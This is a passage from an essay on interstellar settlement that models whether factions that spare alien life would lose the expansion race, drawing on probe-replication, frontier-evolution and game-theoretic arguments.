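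That conclusion depends on a disputed model. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the model's assumptions, without claiming to refute it, and proposes that human-like life was more predictable than Carter's reasoning implies. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expanding civilisations would be visible. If they wouldn't be, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that they don't exist. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), the astronomer David Kipping and his co-author Lewis find the grabby picture in tension with the cosmological principle, the assumption that the universe is much the same everywhere on large scales. Carlsmith calls the reasoning "very fancy" and prefers a simpler explanation of the silence, that life is very rare and the universe very big.

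Partly because of such criticism, Kipping (2026) built a simpler model in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. It includes only the rate at which galaxies produce self-spreading technology, how fast that technology spreads and the earliest date it can start. If it could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of light speed, one origin in every million galaxies would have transformed half of the universe by now. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough.

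Kipping cautions that our own existence does not prove such launches are rarer than this, because observers like us could only appear in regions that had not been transformed, however few those were. Under another way of reasoning, which favours universes with more observers, he finds that about 63% of the universe has most likely already been transformed. He notes that there is no agreed theory for choosing between the two approaches.

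None of these figures applies to microbes. A galaxy could contain a billion worlds with bacteria and no civilisations, or it could contain no life, so what a faction would lose by sparing microbes is best estimated for a range of cases.

### What each rule would cost

Suppose a faction leaves the living planet and the light that falls on it alone, and uses everything else in the system. The Earth has about 3 millionths of the Sun's mass and intercepts about 5 parts in 10 billion of its light. In the invented race in the last section, colonies were still growing by 11% a year when they launched their seeds. At that rate, a colony could make up a loss of 3 millionths by building for another 14 minutes. If every system a lineage settled held a living planet, and it lost this share of its successors in each generation, it would still be 98.5% as large after 5,000 generations as a lineage that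 spared nothing.

The comparison with the Sun could be misleading, because a young colony builds with rock and metal, not the star. Earth makes up about half the mass of the Sun's four rocky planets, but it would be a poor source of material for settlers in a hurry. Pulling it apart against its own gravity would take at least as much energy as the Sun emits in a week, so a colony that collected a millionth of the sunlight would need about 20,000 years. The asteroid belt has only about one 2,500th of Earth's mass, but that is enough for tens of trillions of seeds the size of a battleship, not counting fuel. A colony that launches after a few decades would have no reason to touch the planet.

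Sparing alien life could require a large sacrifice from settlers, but only after their part in the race was over. A civilisation that stayed might surround its star with collectors, which would absorb light and give off all its energy as heat. A complete shell of collectors at three times the Earth's distance from the Sun would add about 150 watts to every square metre of the Earth, which now absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight on average. The Earth would warm by some 30 °C, even though the shell blocked none of its sunlight. To avoid heating an inhabited planet this way, settlers would have to build much farther out, direct the heat elsewhere or leave much of the starlight uncollected.

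A more cautious faction might leave the whole system alone. If one system in a hundred has life, and the faction knows which ones before it launches, it can send its seeds to other systems. A typical star near the Sun has about 270 systems within 30 light years, the distance seeds fly in the invented race, so the faction would have to skip only two or three of them. It would lose more if life tended to occur in the systems that settlers most wanted. It would also lose more if a seed discovered the life only on arrival, since Hanson's seeds cannot fly on to another star.

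Someone who cares about intelligent aliens might go further and leave them a surrounding region to expand into once they learn to travel between stars. The number of systems given up rises with the cube of the region's radius. Near the Sun, about 10 star systems lie within 10 light years of a typical star, and about 10,000 lie within 100 light years. If living worlds are scattered at random, and p is the share of systems that have one, a rule that protects N systems around each living world closes 1 − e^(−pN) of all systems to settlement.

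| What the faction leaves alone | Life in 1 system in 100 | Life in 1 in 10,000 | Life in 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The living system only | 1% of systems | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Everything within 10 light years | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Everything within 100 light years | Practically all | 63% | 1% |

A buffer takes territory from the faction but may barely slow it. With buffers of 10 light years and life in one system in 100, a colony in the invented race could still choose among some 240 open systems within 30 light years, and its seeds could fly straight through a closed region, which would usually be only 20 light years across. Buffers of 100 light years would slow the faction more. Only about one seed in 500 million would survive a flight of 200 light years, so the settlers would have to go around. The detour around a single region directly in their path would add up to about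 110 light years and take a little over 300 years. With 63% of systems closed, the regions would overlap and the detours would be longer.

A faction that protected only civilisations could leave much wider buffers around them. If there were one quiet civilisation per billion stars, the faction could leave each one everything within 1,000 light years, about 10 million systems, and give up about 1% of its territory. A wide buffer would be ruinous only if the faction drew it around microbes and microbes were common.

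The broadest rule would cover any world where life might arise. In the solar system, that could include Earth, Mars, Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus. Rocky planets at moderate temperatures seem to be common around other stars. Kipping mentions rocky planets around stars about 11 billion years old, so such planets have had plenty of time to form. Since most stars will outlast the Sun, a world that is lifeless today may have hundreds of billions of years for life to arise.

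A faction that followed this rule by leaving whole systems alone would have almost nowhere to go. If it left only the worlds themselves, it would give up most of the rock in a typical system but keep the asteroids, which a hurried colony would want. So how much the faction gives up depends much more on how much space it leaves around each world than on how broadly it defines the worlds to be spared.

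### The price of checking

A faction that spares alien life also has to check each world for it, which might take time. Suppose its seeds fly 10 light years at half the speed of light between stops and build for 40 years at each one. Each generation takes 60 years, so a journey of 50,000 light years, about half the width of the galaxy, takes 5,000 stops and 300,000 years. Spending one extra year at each stop to look for life would delay the faction's arrival by 5,000 years. It would be about 820 light years behind when a rival that doesn't check finishes the journey.

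The delay from checking for life would add up over many stops, but it would still be tiny compared with the travel time. Seeds that flew 3 million light years at a time, slightly more than the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, would spend 6 million years on each flight. If they also spent a year checking each stop, they would be 1,000 years behind after a journey of 3 billion light years, which would take 6 billion years. Luck with the launch or landing would easily make a bigger difference.

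Even on short flights, the extra year may be unnecessary. Telescopes at the previous stop could study the next system during the 40 years that the colony spends building, and look for gases that a large surface biosphere would release. A seed that landed on an asteroid could also send small probes to the planets while it began mining. The check would then require extra mass for the probes but no extra time, provided the colony could do without the planets that might have life until it had an answer.

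On some worlds, finding out whether there is life would take longer than 40 years. Life on a planet's surface might be obvious from a distance, but microbes in an ocean beneath kilometres of ice, or deep in warm rock, could go undetected without drilling, and a few holes with no sign of life would not prove that a world was lifeless. A faction would have to decide in advance what its seeds should do when the evidence is unclear. If they may use any world where no life has been found, a hurried search will miss the kind of life that is hardest to find. Requiring them to leave a world alone until someone has shown that it is lifeless may mean they can never use it, but while there are asteroids to mine, they won't lose their place at the frontier by waiting.

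## Would selection have time to remove restraint?

Sparing a living planet would mean giving up a few millionths of a colony's resources, and a stricter rule might mean giving up 1%. The effect of such losses depends on how many generations they continue. At a loss of 1% per generation, selection would shrink a lineage to almost nothing over 1,000 generations, but by only 3% over three.

### Thousands of stops, or three

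The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. A lineage that crossed it in flights of 10 light years would found 10,000 colonies one after another, and one that crossed it in flights of 30 light years would found about 3,300.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out a route with almost no stops. To find out how many other civilisations could have reached us by now, they first asked what humans could do. They allowed any technology that known physics permits, assuming that people will eventually build whatever nature builds, including things that copy themselves, and that machines can take over any task people perform.

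In their plan, automated mines turn the planet Mercury into a swarm of mirrors around the Sun, and the mirrors power more mining. Starting from one square kilometre of solar panels, this loop uses up Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four. The swarm then powers electromagnetic guns that fire seeds directly at other galaxies. Each seed consists of a 30-gram self-copying machine and a rocket to stop it. The machine is heavier than the smallest acorns, which weigh about a gram and can each grow into a tree. At 99% of light speed, dust would destroy most seeds on the longest flights, so the plan calls for 40 per galaxy.

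| Rocket used for stopping | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Farthest galaxies reached | Galaxies within reach | Seeds per galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4 billion light years | 116 million | 2 |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 2 |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 13 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 40 |

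The fusion version needs the most energy, and the swarm would collect that much in six hours. If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the launches would take 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with a flight of billions of years. A seed that reaches a galaxy builds its own swarm and launches seeds at all of the galaxy's stars almost at once. Nearly every star would then be two or three generations of seeds from home.

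Armstrong and Sandberg pointed out that Hanson's argument relies on short jumps and many generations. Because their own route has so few generations, they expected no tendency to waste resources and thought that one civilisation could keep the same motives across all its colonies.

| Route | Generations | Share left if restraint costs 1% per generation | Cost per generation that would halve a lineage |
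|---|---|---|---|
| 10-light-year flights across the Milky Way | 10,000 | Practically none | 0.007% |
| 30-light-year flights across the Milky Way | 3,300 | Practically none | 0.02% |
| Flights of 3 million light years between galaxies, for 3 billion light years | 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.07% |
| Direct launch to a galaxy, then to its stars | 3 | 97% | 21% |

A rule that spares only the living planet puts its followers at a disadvantage of about 0.0003% per generation, which is too small to halve a lineage on any of these routes. A 1% disadvantage would wipe out a rule's followers on the hopping routes but barely affect them on the direct route.

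Factions in a race can't choose the direct route just to preserve restraint. Stops take time, so they would do best with long flights where flying is safe and short ones where it isn't. Armstrong and Sandberg considered dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design. Dust is much thicker inside a galaxy, and they allowed that seeds might have to leave from staging posts a few thousand light years or more outside ours. They also warned that ten times as much dust between galaxies would make it hard to get beyond our small local group. Their formula suggests a milder effect, since the same number of seeds would still reach a tenth as far, and about four million galaxies lie within that distance.

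*Relativistic Colonization* objects that a seed which sleeps all the way would lose to one that copies itself in flight. The sleeper arrives alone and has to spread out. In the post's example, it has a head start of 20,000 years, so it can spread at most 20,000 light years before its rival arrives as a fleet already wide enough to take the rest of the galaxy. Copying in flight would bring back competition and many generations. One commenter doubted that a seed could gather material in flight, since it would have to bring everything it collected up to its own speed. Whoever sends the sleepers could also aim a hundred times as many seeds at different parts of each galaxy from the start. In the fusion version, this would take 25 days of the swarm's energy instead of six hours, and it would add no generations.

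### The edge of the reachable universe

The space between galaxies is growing, and the growth is speeding up. Let *a* be the distance between galaxies compared with today, so that *a* is 2 when they are twice as far apart. If a lineage keeps up a speed *u*, the distance it covers on a map of today's universe is

distance = ∫ (u / a) dt

Kipping uses this formula for the spread of his settled regions. Once *a* reaches 2, a year of flight crosses only half as much of the map as it does now. In the far future *a* will grow exponentially, so each year adds less distance on the map and the total never passes a fixed limit. For light that leaves today, the limit is roughly 16 billion light years. Settlers can never reach anything farther away, and the longer they wait to leave, the fewer galaxies they can reach.

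The expansion of the universe also slows a coasting seed relative to the galaxies it passes, so a fission seed launched at half the speed of light can reach only 4 billion light years, while a lineage that kept up that speed could reach nearly 8 billion. Settlers can restore their speed by stopping to build and launch new seeds, which lets them reach galaxies that direct launches can't. About half a dozen well-spaced stops would recover most of the difference, so even these settlers would need few generations.

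A limit on distance also limits how much a fast faction can take from a slower one. Suppose the Keepers, who spare living worlds, and the Takers, who don't, each hold half of the galaxies within 3 million light years and spread outwards by short hops. If the Keepers are slower by a fraction *d*, Takers near the border keep cutting in ahead of them. While the settled region grows from radius *r* to radius *R*, the border swings into Keeper territory by an angle of about

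√(2d) × ln(R/r) radians

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold growth of the region moves the border by the same angle. As the region grows from 3 million to 13 billion light years, ln(R/r) reaches only 8.4. Keepers would end up with 32% of the frontier if they were 0.1% slower than the Takers, and 4% if they were 1% slower. In an endless universe, the Takers would eventually surround even the Keepers who were 0.1% slower, but only after travelling about 400 billion times farther than any seed in the plan could go.

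### Can a seed copy its rules exactly?

These figures assume that the Keepers' descendants remain Keepers. Sagan and Newman gave a reason to doubt this in their 1983 dispute with the physicist Frank Tipler over why no alien probes have reached us. They argued that a prudent civilisation would never build self-copying machines, because a copying error might produce one that attacked its makers or turned the whole galaxy into copies of itself.

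Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, thought the best answer to Sagan and Newman was already in the Tipler paper they were criticising. Engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and design a machine so that a faulty copy never starts. One way is to use a checksum, a number the parent computes from all its instructions and sends with them. The new seed repeats the calculation before it switches on, and shuts down if the two numbers differ. With a 256-bit checksum, a common length today, a random error has about one chance in 10^77 of going unnoticed. A checksum does not stop anyone from deliberately changing the instructions and computing a new number.

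Wiley also compared seeds with cells. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, one per star. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He concluded that the risk of a runaway seed anywhere in the galaxy should be about a 100,000th of one person's risk of cancer. Counting all the copies makes sense for that risk, but gradual change builds up along a single line of descent, where the numbers are much closer. A line of stem cells in the gut divides perhaps a few thousand times in a lifetime, and a line of seeds crossing the galaxy copies itself 10,000 times.

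Wiley argued that one faulty copy of a probe could do only limited damage. Chyba and Hand had suggested that mutant probes would hunt the others and slow their spread. He replied that the hunters would set out later, from a single point, and could not catch probes already moving away at top speed. A mutant that had lost its rule about living worlds would have the same trouble overtaking its relatives at the frontier. But living worlds stay in place, so the mutant could work back through the settled region and take any that were unguarded. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) repeats a similar exception from Wiley's work, that probes waiting in explored regions remain exposed to predators.

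### Changing conduct without changing the text

A more serious difficulty is that a seed's conduct can change while its instructions stay the same. For example, the United States added a promise of "equal protection of the laws" to its constitution in 1868. The Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that this promise allowed segregated railway carriages, then ruled in 1954 that the same words forbade segregated schools.

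A seed would also have to interpret its rules. Suppose the Keepers' instructions tell seeds to leave living worlds alone, and one seed finds a warm pond where chemicals help make more of one another but nothing has a cell or a gene. The colony decides that this isn't life and records its reasons. A later colony finds something slightly more complicated, consults the record, and reaches the same conclusion. After a few hundred such decisions, the rule might protect only animals, even though every copy of its text had passed its checksum. Colonies that interpreted the rule narrowly would also have slightly more material to build with, so selection could favor narrow interpretations even without copying errors.

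Wiley wrote that if we can't imagine a runaway happening to a group of brilliant, wise humans exploring the galaxy, we should dismiss it for probes as well. It is hard to imagine such people turning the galaxy into copies of themselves, but easy to imagine them changing their minds about microbes over 300,000 years, so his test weakens his own case here. He also expected probes to be capable of deep introspection, which would help them notice a damaged copy but might also lead them to question a rule.

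A colony could limit this drift by loading its seeds with the original instructions and the original mind, leaving out whatever it had concluded since it landed. Each generation would then start from the same point and have only a few decades to change. The colony could still pass on better engine designs. But a colony that had come to think the rule silly would be tempted to change it before loading the seeds. The direct route gives settlers fewer occasions to change their minds, because seeds can't reconsider anything while they sleep for billions of years on the way.

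### A mixed start needs no mutation

Even perfect copying and faithful interpretation would not protect restraint if the factions left with different values, since Hanson's model requires only that values vary or that they change. Suppose 100 factions of equal size set out, 99 of them Keepers and one of them Takers, and their values never change. If restraint leaves the Keepers with 1% fewer successors in each generation, the Takers' descendants make up half of the frontier after about 460 generations and 99% of it after about 910. With flights of 10 light years, 910 generations would take them less than a tenth of the way across the galaxy.

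If the Keepers spare only the living planet, which slows their growth by 3 millionths per generation, the Takers start with 1% of the frontier and still have 1% after 10,000 generations. So the rule's strictness affects the result far more than how accurately seeds copy it. The calculation also assumes that the factions' colonies are thoroughly mixed, so every Keeper competes with Takers. If each faction held its own region, they would compete only along the borders, and the Takers' share would grow more slowly.

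With only a few factions, other differences could easily matter more than restraint. A faction might have better engines, leave ten years earlier or accept more risk. If the fastest faction happened to spare living worlds, the Keepers would win despite the slight handicap of their rule, and their restraint would spread across the galaxy.

### Toads and microbes at the edge

Biologists have watched populations evolve as they spread into new territory. In 1935 people released about a hundred cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that damaged sugar cane, and the toads spread west across northern Australia. Phillips, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads*, caught toads as the front reached a site near Darwin, measured their leg length relative to body size and tracked some with radio transmitters. Toads with longer legs moved faster and arrived first,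 and toads at the front had longer legs than toads in long-established populations. The front had sped up from roughly 10 kilometres a year to more than 50.

The toads at the front might have moved faster only because they lived in empty country with plenty of food. *Evolutionarily accelerated invasions* (Phillips, Brown and Shine, 2010) tested for an inherited difference by breeding toads from populations of different ages and comparing their offspring. The offspring of toads from the front dispersed faster than the offspring of toads from the long-settled range, as their parents had. The change took roughly 70 generations, which is far more than three but far fewer than a lineage would need to hop across the galaxy.

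Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011) explained in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time* how toads at an invasion front could become faster over generations even if fast toads had no more young than slow ones. Only fast toads reach the front, so they breed with each other there. Some of their young are faster than either parent and form the next front. Seeds would also sort themselves by speed, but they would not breed. A faction whose seeds were all identical would gain nothing from this, because sorting could only favor the fastest of the designs that left home.

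Designers can also deliberately make the kind of change that took the toads 70 generations to evolve. They can calculate the best design before launch and radio improvements to the seeds afterward. This could make restraint disappear faster, since a worried faction might drop its rule as soon as the calculation showed a disadvantage. It could also help preserve restraint, because a faction that knew the size of the disadvantage in advance could decide that restraint was worth it.

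The evidence from toads is strongest for traits that directly affect speed, such as leg length. Sparing a planet has a far weaker effect on a seed's speed, and experiments with microbes suggest that chance can outweigh weak effects. Hallatschek, Hersen and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic drift at expanding frontiers promotes gene segregation*, mixed two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that differed only in the colour of their fluorescent label, and put a drop of the mixture on a plate of nutrient jelly. The middle of the colony stayed mixed, but as the colony spread, its edge broke up into large sectors of a single colour. Neither strain had an advantage. Only a thin band of cells at the edge could grow into empty space, and chance decided which strain took over each stretch. Yeast colonies also formed sectors.

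A frontier of seeds would have a similarly thin edge, so whole regions could belong to Keepers or Takers by chance, particularly in the early generations, when there were few colonies. The comparison with bacteria is loose. Seeds would fly over their neighbours instead of pushing against them, which would make the borders between factions less tidy.

Chance doesn't cancel selection where the advantage is large. Gralka and colleagues (2016), in *Allele surfing promotes microbial adaptation from standing variation*, started colonies from a mixture that already contained a fitter strain. The average fitness of the microbes rose more in colonies that spread across a surface than in populations that grew without a moving edge. The experiment resembles a mixed start because it didn't rely on new mutations. It doesn't establish how small an advantage selection can still act on, and the disadvantage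 of sparing one planet per system is far smaller than the differences such experiments can measure.

### Would expansion favour expansionists?

Jim Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, generalised Hanson's idea beyond the frontier. He argues that, all else equal, the civilisations with the most territory will tend to hold the values that most encourage expansion. For example, he expects agents who value spreading for its own sake to colonise more than agents who dislike causing "space pollution".

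Buhler thinks that selection within a civilisation is much stronger than selection between civilisations, unless the civilisation fixes its values early. In that case, only selection between civilisations remains. Rival human factions that had each fixed their values would be like his separate civilisations. They would keep whatever differences they started with, and selection could change only how much territory each one held.

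He calls the thesis trivially true but is unsure how much it matters. Advanced AI might speed up selection inside a civilisation, and settlers competing to survive might no longer be free to believe almost anything they like, as many people are today. But if factions can put off their aims until they have expanded, like Shulman's Eudaimonians, selection would do little to remove those aims. This applies less to a rule about sparing living worlds, because factions would have to follow it while they expand.

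In the comments, one reader guessed that selection between civilisations is extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak. He argued that selection needs many diverse agents competing for a long time, and that the people trying to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more grabby than average. Buhler replied by describing two groups, "pure grabbers" and "safe grabbers", the second of which wants to expand only if it can do so safely. If the groups race, he expects the pure grabbers to win. Alternatively, the safe grabbers might join the pure grabbers' project to make it more careful, and be pushed out one by one for slowing it down.

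Buhler's second story could happen before any seed leaves, and the direct route does not prevent it. If three generations settle a galaxy, whoever writes the instructions for the first seed decides how any life in billions of systems is treated. A team that wanted a longer search for microbes on each world might be overruled in a planning meeting.

Other commenters raised points more favourable to restraint. One pointed out that if travelling at nearly the speed of light takes few resources, slightly grabby civilisations will spread about as fast as extremely grabby ones. Another asked whether every path to the most advanced technology includes a step that some values forbid. Nobody has identified a step that requires destroying a living world. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would use less than a thousandth of the solar system's planetary mass, all of it from lifeless Mercury.

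### Would aggressive civilisations destroy themselves first?

Sagan and Newman are best known for arguing, contrary to Buhler, that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their own weapons before they can settle much of the galaxy. Hanson's paper quotes a similar prediction by the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who expected the distances between stars to confine each civilisation to a finite system, where the limits of growth would eliminate any that could not replace material goals with non-material ones.

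The two theses are compatible because they describe different stages. A civilisation could become peaceful enough to survive its own weapons, and its factions could then compete for territory in a race that rewarded whoever moved fastest. A comment on Buhler's post puts the stages in this order, with self-destruction removing some values before expansion favours others. The question is whether the earlier stage would remove the people who would harm alien life.

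Selection would have little time to remove restraint. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the last launch could come as little as a few decades after the invention of dangerous technologies. Humans have had nuclear weapons for more than 80 years, and several states that fight wars still have them. Once seeds reach other stars, no single war is likely to destroy everyone, so war stops working as a filter.

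A civilisation may also survive its own weapons through fear rather than mutual respect, as states with nuclear weapons can avoid war because each is afraid of the others. Its aggressive factions would then remain intact, and fear would give them no reason to spare alien microbes, which can't retaliate.

A shared wish to stay at home would also be unlikely to reach everyone. Armstrong and Sandberg list groups that might launch seeds on their own, including utilitarians who want to spread happiness, enthusiasts such as the British Interplanetary Society, some religious groups, and criminals or oppressed minorities trying to escape. Kipping cites Wright and colleagues (2014), who use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explaining an empty sky by assuming that all civilisations make the same choice. A faction's rule to spare living worlds has the same problem, since one group without the rule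 is enough to break the pattern.

Sagan and Newman's fear of mutating machines could even make matters worse. If careful factions refused to build self-copying seeds because they feared errors, only careless factions would build them, and they would have the galaxy to themselves. Sagan and Newman suggested that some civilisations might build machines to hunt the runaway machines, but according to Kipping, Forgan (2019) found that such hunters would not meaningfully reduce the number of probes. Careful factions would then have to stop the careless factions' launches or send seeds of their own.

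## What happens to alien life when some factions spare it and others do not?

A faction that spares alien life can do well in the race and still fail to save any of it. Suppose one faction, the Keepers, settles about 99% of the Milky Way's 100 billion star systems but stays out of every system with a living planet. A rival faction, the Takers, holds the other 1%, or a billion systems. If one system in 10,000 has life, the Takers could reach all 10 million living planets by sending one seed from one colony in a hundred. They would have good reason to, because the systems the Keepers left empty would be the last ones with untouched asteroids.

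Whether a planet's life survives depends on which faction reaches it first and whether that faction can keep others out. Sandberg models the arrival as a race between two groups that start from the same place at the same time.

### The side with more resources

The groups in Sandberg's model can turn matter into energy without waste, so he measures everything a group owns as a single mass, R. The group builds seeds from a fraction f of that mass and burns the rest to launch them. Their speed, as a share of light speed, is then

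v = √(1 − f²)

A group that makes half its mass into seeds and burns the rest to launch them sends them out at 87% of light speed. If it makes only a tenth into seeds, they leave at 99.5%. A group with more mass can send seeds of the same mass to the same places and burn more to launch them, so its seeds fly faster.

Suppose the Keepers own 55% of all resources and the Takers own 45%, and each side builds seeds from a mass equal to 25% of the total. The Keepers' seeds fly at 89% of light speed and the Takers' at 83%, so the Keepers arrive 80 years earlier on a flight of 1,000 light years. With a modest lead in resources, the Keepers reach every system first and claim them all. If the Takers had the 55%, they would claim every living planet.

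This calculation does not include the number of people on each side. If nine people in ten wanted to spare alien life but controlled only 45% of the resources, they would arrive second everywhere. A faction's wealth helps only if it is spent on the race. A rich country whose citizens love wildlife but that spends 1% of its income on settlement could lose to a much poorer company that spends everything.

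Sandberg points out that the weaker side could give up most of its targets and use the freed resources to reach a few desirable ones first. This would suit the Keepers, who care most about a small number of systems. If one system in 100 has life and the Takers spread their resources evenly over all systems, Keepers with a twentieth of the Takers' resources could devote five times as much to each living system by targeting only those.

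Sandberg adds that a stronger group that anticipated this could shift its resources and still win, though it would have to give up some other targets, at least at first. The Takers might not bother, since they have no use for the life. But they might compete for living planets if they expected to sell them back to the Keepers. The Keepers would also need to know where the life was before they launched, so the plan would do little to protect microbes hidden under ice.

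At the practical speed limit, where launching becomes a gamble, Sandberg gives the weaker group's chance of winning as the ratio of its resources to its rival's. If he means the odds of winning, a group with a third of its rival's resources would win one in four contested systems. He expects the richer group to use its surplus on systems it is certain to get, leaving the poorer group with the risky ones.

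The speed limit helps alien life when the Keepers have few resources and hurts it when they have many. With 10% of the resources, the Keepers would save no contested planets below the limit but might save one in ten at the limit. With 90%, they would save every contested planet below the limit but lose about one in ten at the limit.

### Winning from behind

A group with fewer resources can also win by gathering more first. In Sandberg's example, the first group holds 80% of a solar system's resources and makes the 200-light-year flight described earlier in 240 years. The second group can reach only 55% of light speed, so a direct flight would take it 361 years. Instead it settles nearby systems, which hold about 0.004 solar systems' worth of material per cubic light year, and pools their resources for one fast launch. It arrives after 214 years.

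The second group's resources grow with the cube of the time it spends gathering, because it spreads outward in a sphere. By Sandberg's formula, the best time to launch is after about 13 years, when the group has spread about 7 light years and holds about six solar systems' worth of material, enough to fly at 99% of light speed. If it launches before year 7, it has too few resources to catch up, and if it waits beyond year 40, it could not catch up even at light speed.

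A rule about alien life could matter a good deal in those first years. If one of the six nearby systems has a living planet and the Keepers stay out of the whole system, they launch with a sixth less material and arrive about nine months later. That is a very short delay in two centuries, but it would be enough to lose an open race against an equal rival. If they left only the planet alone and mined the asteroids, they would give up almost nothing.

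The example makes the strategy look better than it is, for two reasons. It ignores the time needed to turn a new system into a launch site, which Sandberg had earlier estimated at about 40 years. That delay would cancel the whole gain on a flight of 200 light years, but would hardly matter on one of 2 million. The example also depends on the first group making what Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake. That group could have sent faster seeds to the same nearby systems, claimed them and then launched for the distant one. If neither side makes such a mistake, the richer one wins again, and both rush to take everything close to home.

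An early lead can grow in the same way before anyone leaves the solar system. In the comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader argues that starting to grow a year earlier would be decisive, and that factions with the right technology would therefore not let a rival do so. The size of the lead depends on how fast industry in space doubles. If it doubles every five years, a year's head start gives a faction 15% more industry than its rival, which is enough to win Sandberg's open race. If it doubles every four weeks, the leader would have about 8,000 times as much, unless it ran out of material first.

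A commenter on Carlsmith's talk worries that a race to launch early would disadvantage people who want to reflect more. Sparing alien life takes some reflection, because a faction has to decide what counts as life and how much space to leave it.

### Two factions and one living planet

The race determines which faction arrives first, but what happens next depends on what each faction wants and what it expects the other to do. Suppose two factions can both reach a system with a planet that has alien life, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to spare the planet or take it.

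| | B spares the planet | B takes the planet |
|---|---|---|
| **A spares the planet** | Each gets V | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A takes the planet** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | Each gets 0.5 |

The planet's materials are worth 2 to a faction that takes them unopposed. If both factions try to take them, each has an even chance of success, worth 1 on average, and spends 0.5 on the attempt, as the contest model described earlier predicts for two equal rivals. If both leave the planet alone, each gains V, whether it values the life for its own sake, for science or for some other reason.

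If V is 3, each faction does best by doing whatever the other does. If B spares the planet, A gets 3 by sparing it and 2 by taking it. If B takes it, A gets 0.5 by also taking it and nothing by sparing it. Both factions would like the planet to survive, but they might still destroy it out of mistrust. Sparing it is the better choice for A only if A thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will do the same. That threshold rises to 83% if V is 2.1 and falls to 11% if V is 6.

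If V is 1, each faction does better by taking the planet, whatever the other does. By taking it, A gets 2 instead of 1 if B spares it, and 0.5 instead of nothing if B takes it. The same holds for B, so both take it and each gets 0.5, though each would have had 1 if both had spared it.

When V is 3, the factions need only a good reason to believe each other. They might let each other inspect the instructions in their seeds, or launch together under observation. Once each faction is confident that the other will spare the planet, neither wants to break the arrangement, so neither has to threaten the other.

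The same inspections would fail if V were 1, because a faction certain that its rival would spare the planet would take it and collect 2. Someone would have to change what the factions gain. A penalty of more than 1 for taking the planet, or an equally large reward for leaving it alone, would make sparing it the better choice whatever the other faction did. People inside the factions could also try to change minds, because raising V above 2 would turn the second case into the first.

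Repeated meetings could also help. Suppose the two factions meet at one living system after another, and each responds to a broken promise by taking every planet from then on. A faction that always spares gets 1 each time, while one that cheats gets 2 once and 0.5 at each later meeting. Sparing gives the higher expected total if the chance of another meeting is always above two in three. This assumes that news of the cheating reaches the other faction before the next meeting, which is hard over interstellar distances.

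If V is below 0.5, the factions would rather fight over the planet than leave it alone, so an agreement to spare it would appeal to them only if it came with a penalty or a payment. This applies to a pure expander, for which V is zero.

The factions may also differ in V. Suppose it is 3 for A and 1 for B. B takes the planet whatever A does, so A gets 0.5 by joining in and nothing by holding back. If A knows this and looks only at these payoffs, it helps destroy a planet it wanted to save. A would also join in if it were unsure about its rival but believed that more than two thirds of its possible rivals were like B.

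If A thinks killing the planet's life is wrong in itself, it would weigh that wrong against the gain of 0.5. If the wrong outweighs the gain, A spares the planet and carries on settling other systems with a clear conscience, but B takes the planet and its life dies, as it would have if A had taken it.

In a real race the factions would probably not choose at the same moment. If A arrives first and visibly spares the planet, B can respond to what A has done, and with V at 3 it would spare the planet too. Mistrust is then much less of a problem. But an unguarded planet survives only if every later visitor also spares it. If each visitor has a 1% chance of taking it, the planet has a 37% chance of surviving 100 visits.

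### Claiming a planet in order to protect it

The Keepers could avoid depending on their rivals' choices by settling the system themselves and leaving a garrison to guard the planet. In the game above, Keepers with V at 3 who face a faction like B get 3 minus the cost of the garrison. This is better than the 0.5 they would get by joining in if the garrison costs less than 2.5, which is more than the planet's materials are worth to anyone.

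A garrison might require much less than that, since a colony in the hypothetical race could make up a 1% loss with about a month of extra building. The garrison would drop out of the race because it has to stay behind as the frontier moves on. It could still protect the planet, provided the guards remained committed to doing so for as long as the planet needed them.

The Keepers have to reach a living system first to guard it, so protecting alien life gives them a new reason to hurry. The contest model gives a rough idea of how much harder they would race. Suppose a living system is worth 2 to the Takers, who want its materials, and 6 to the Keepers, who want the planet alive.

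| | Keepers spend | Takers spend | Keepers' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both value the system at 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The Keepers value it at 6 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 75% |

The Keepers more than double their spending, and the Takers cut theirs because they gain less from each extra attempt against a rival that spends so heavily. The two factions' combined spending rises by half, but the planet's life is more likely to be spared. If only one system in 100 has life, the Keepers' spending across the whole race rises by a little over 1%. The easiest way for them to find that extra 1% would be to use the lifeless systems as thoroughly as the Takers do.

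The Takers in this model care only about materials, but real rivals might also fear the garrison. A station that can shoot down an incoming seed can also attack a neighbour's colony, and an observer several light years away couldn't easily tell a nature reserve from a forward base. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one side takes for its own safety make others feel less safe.

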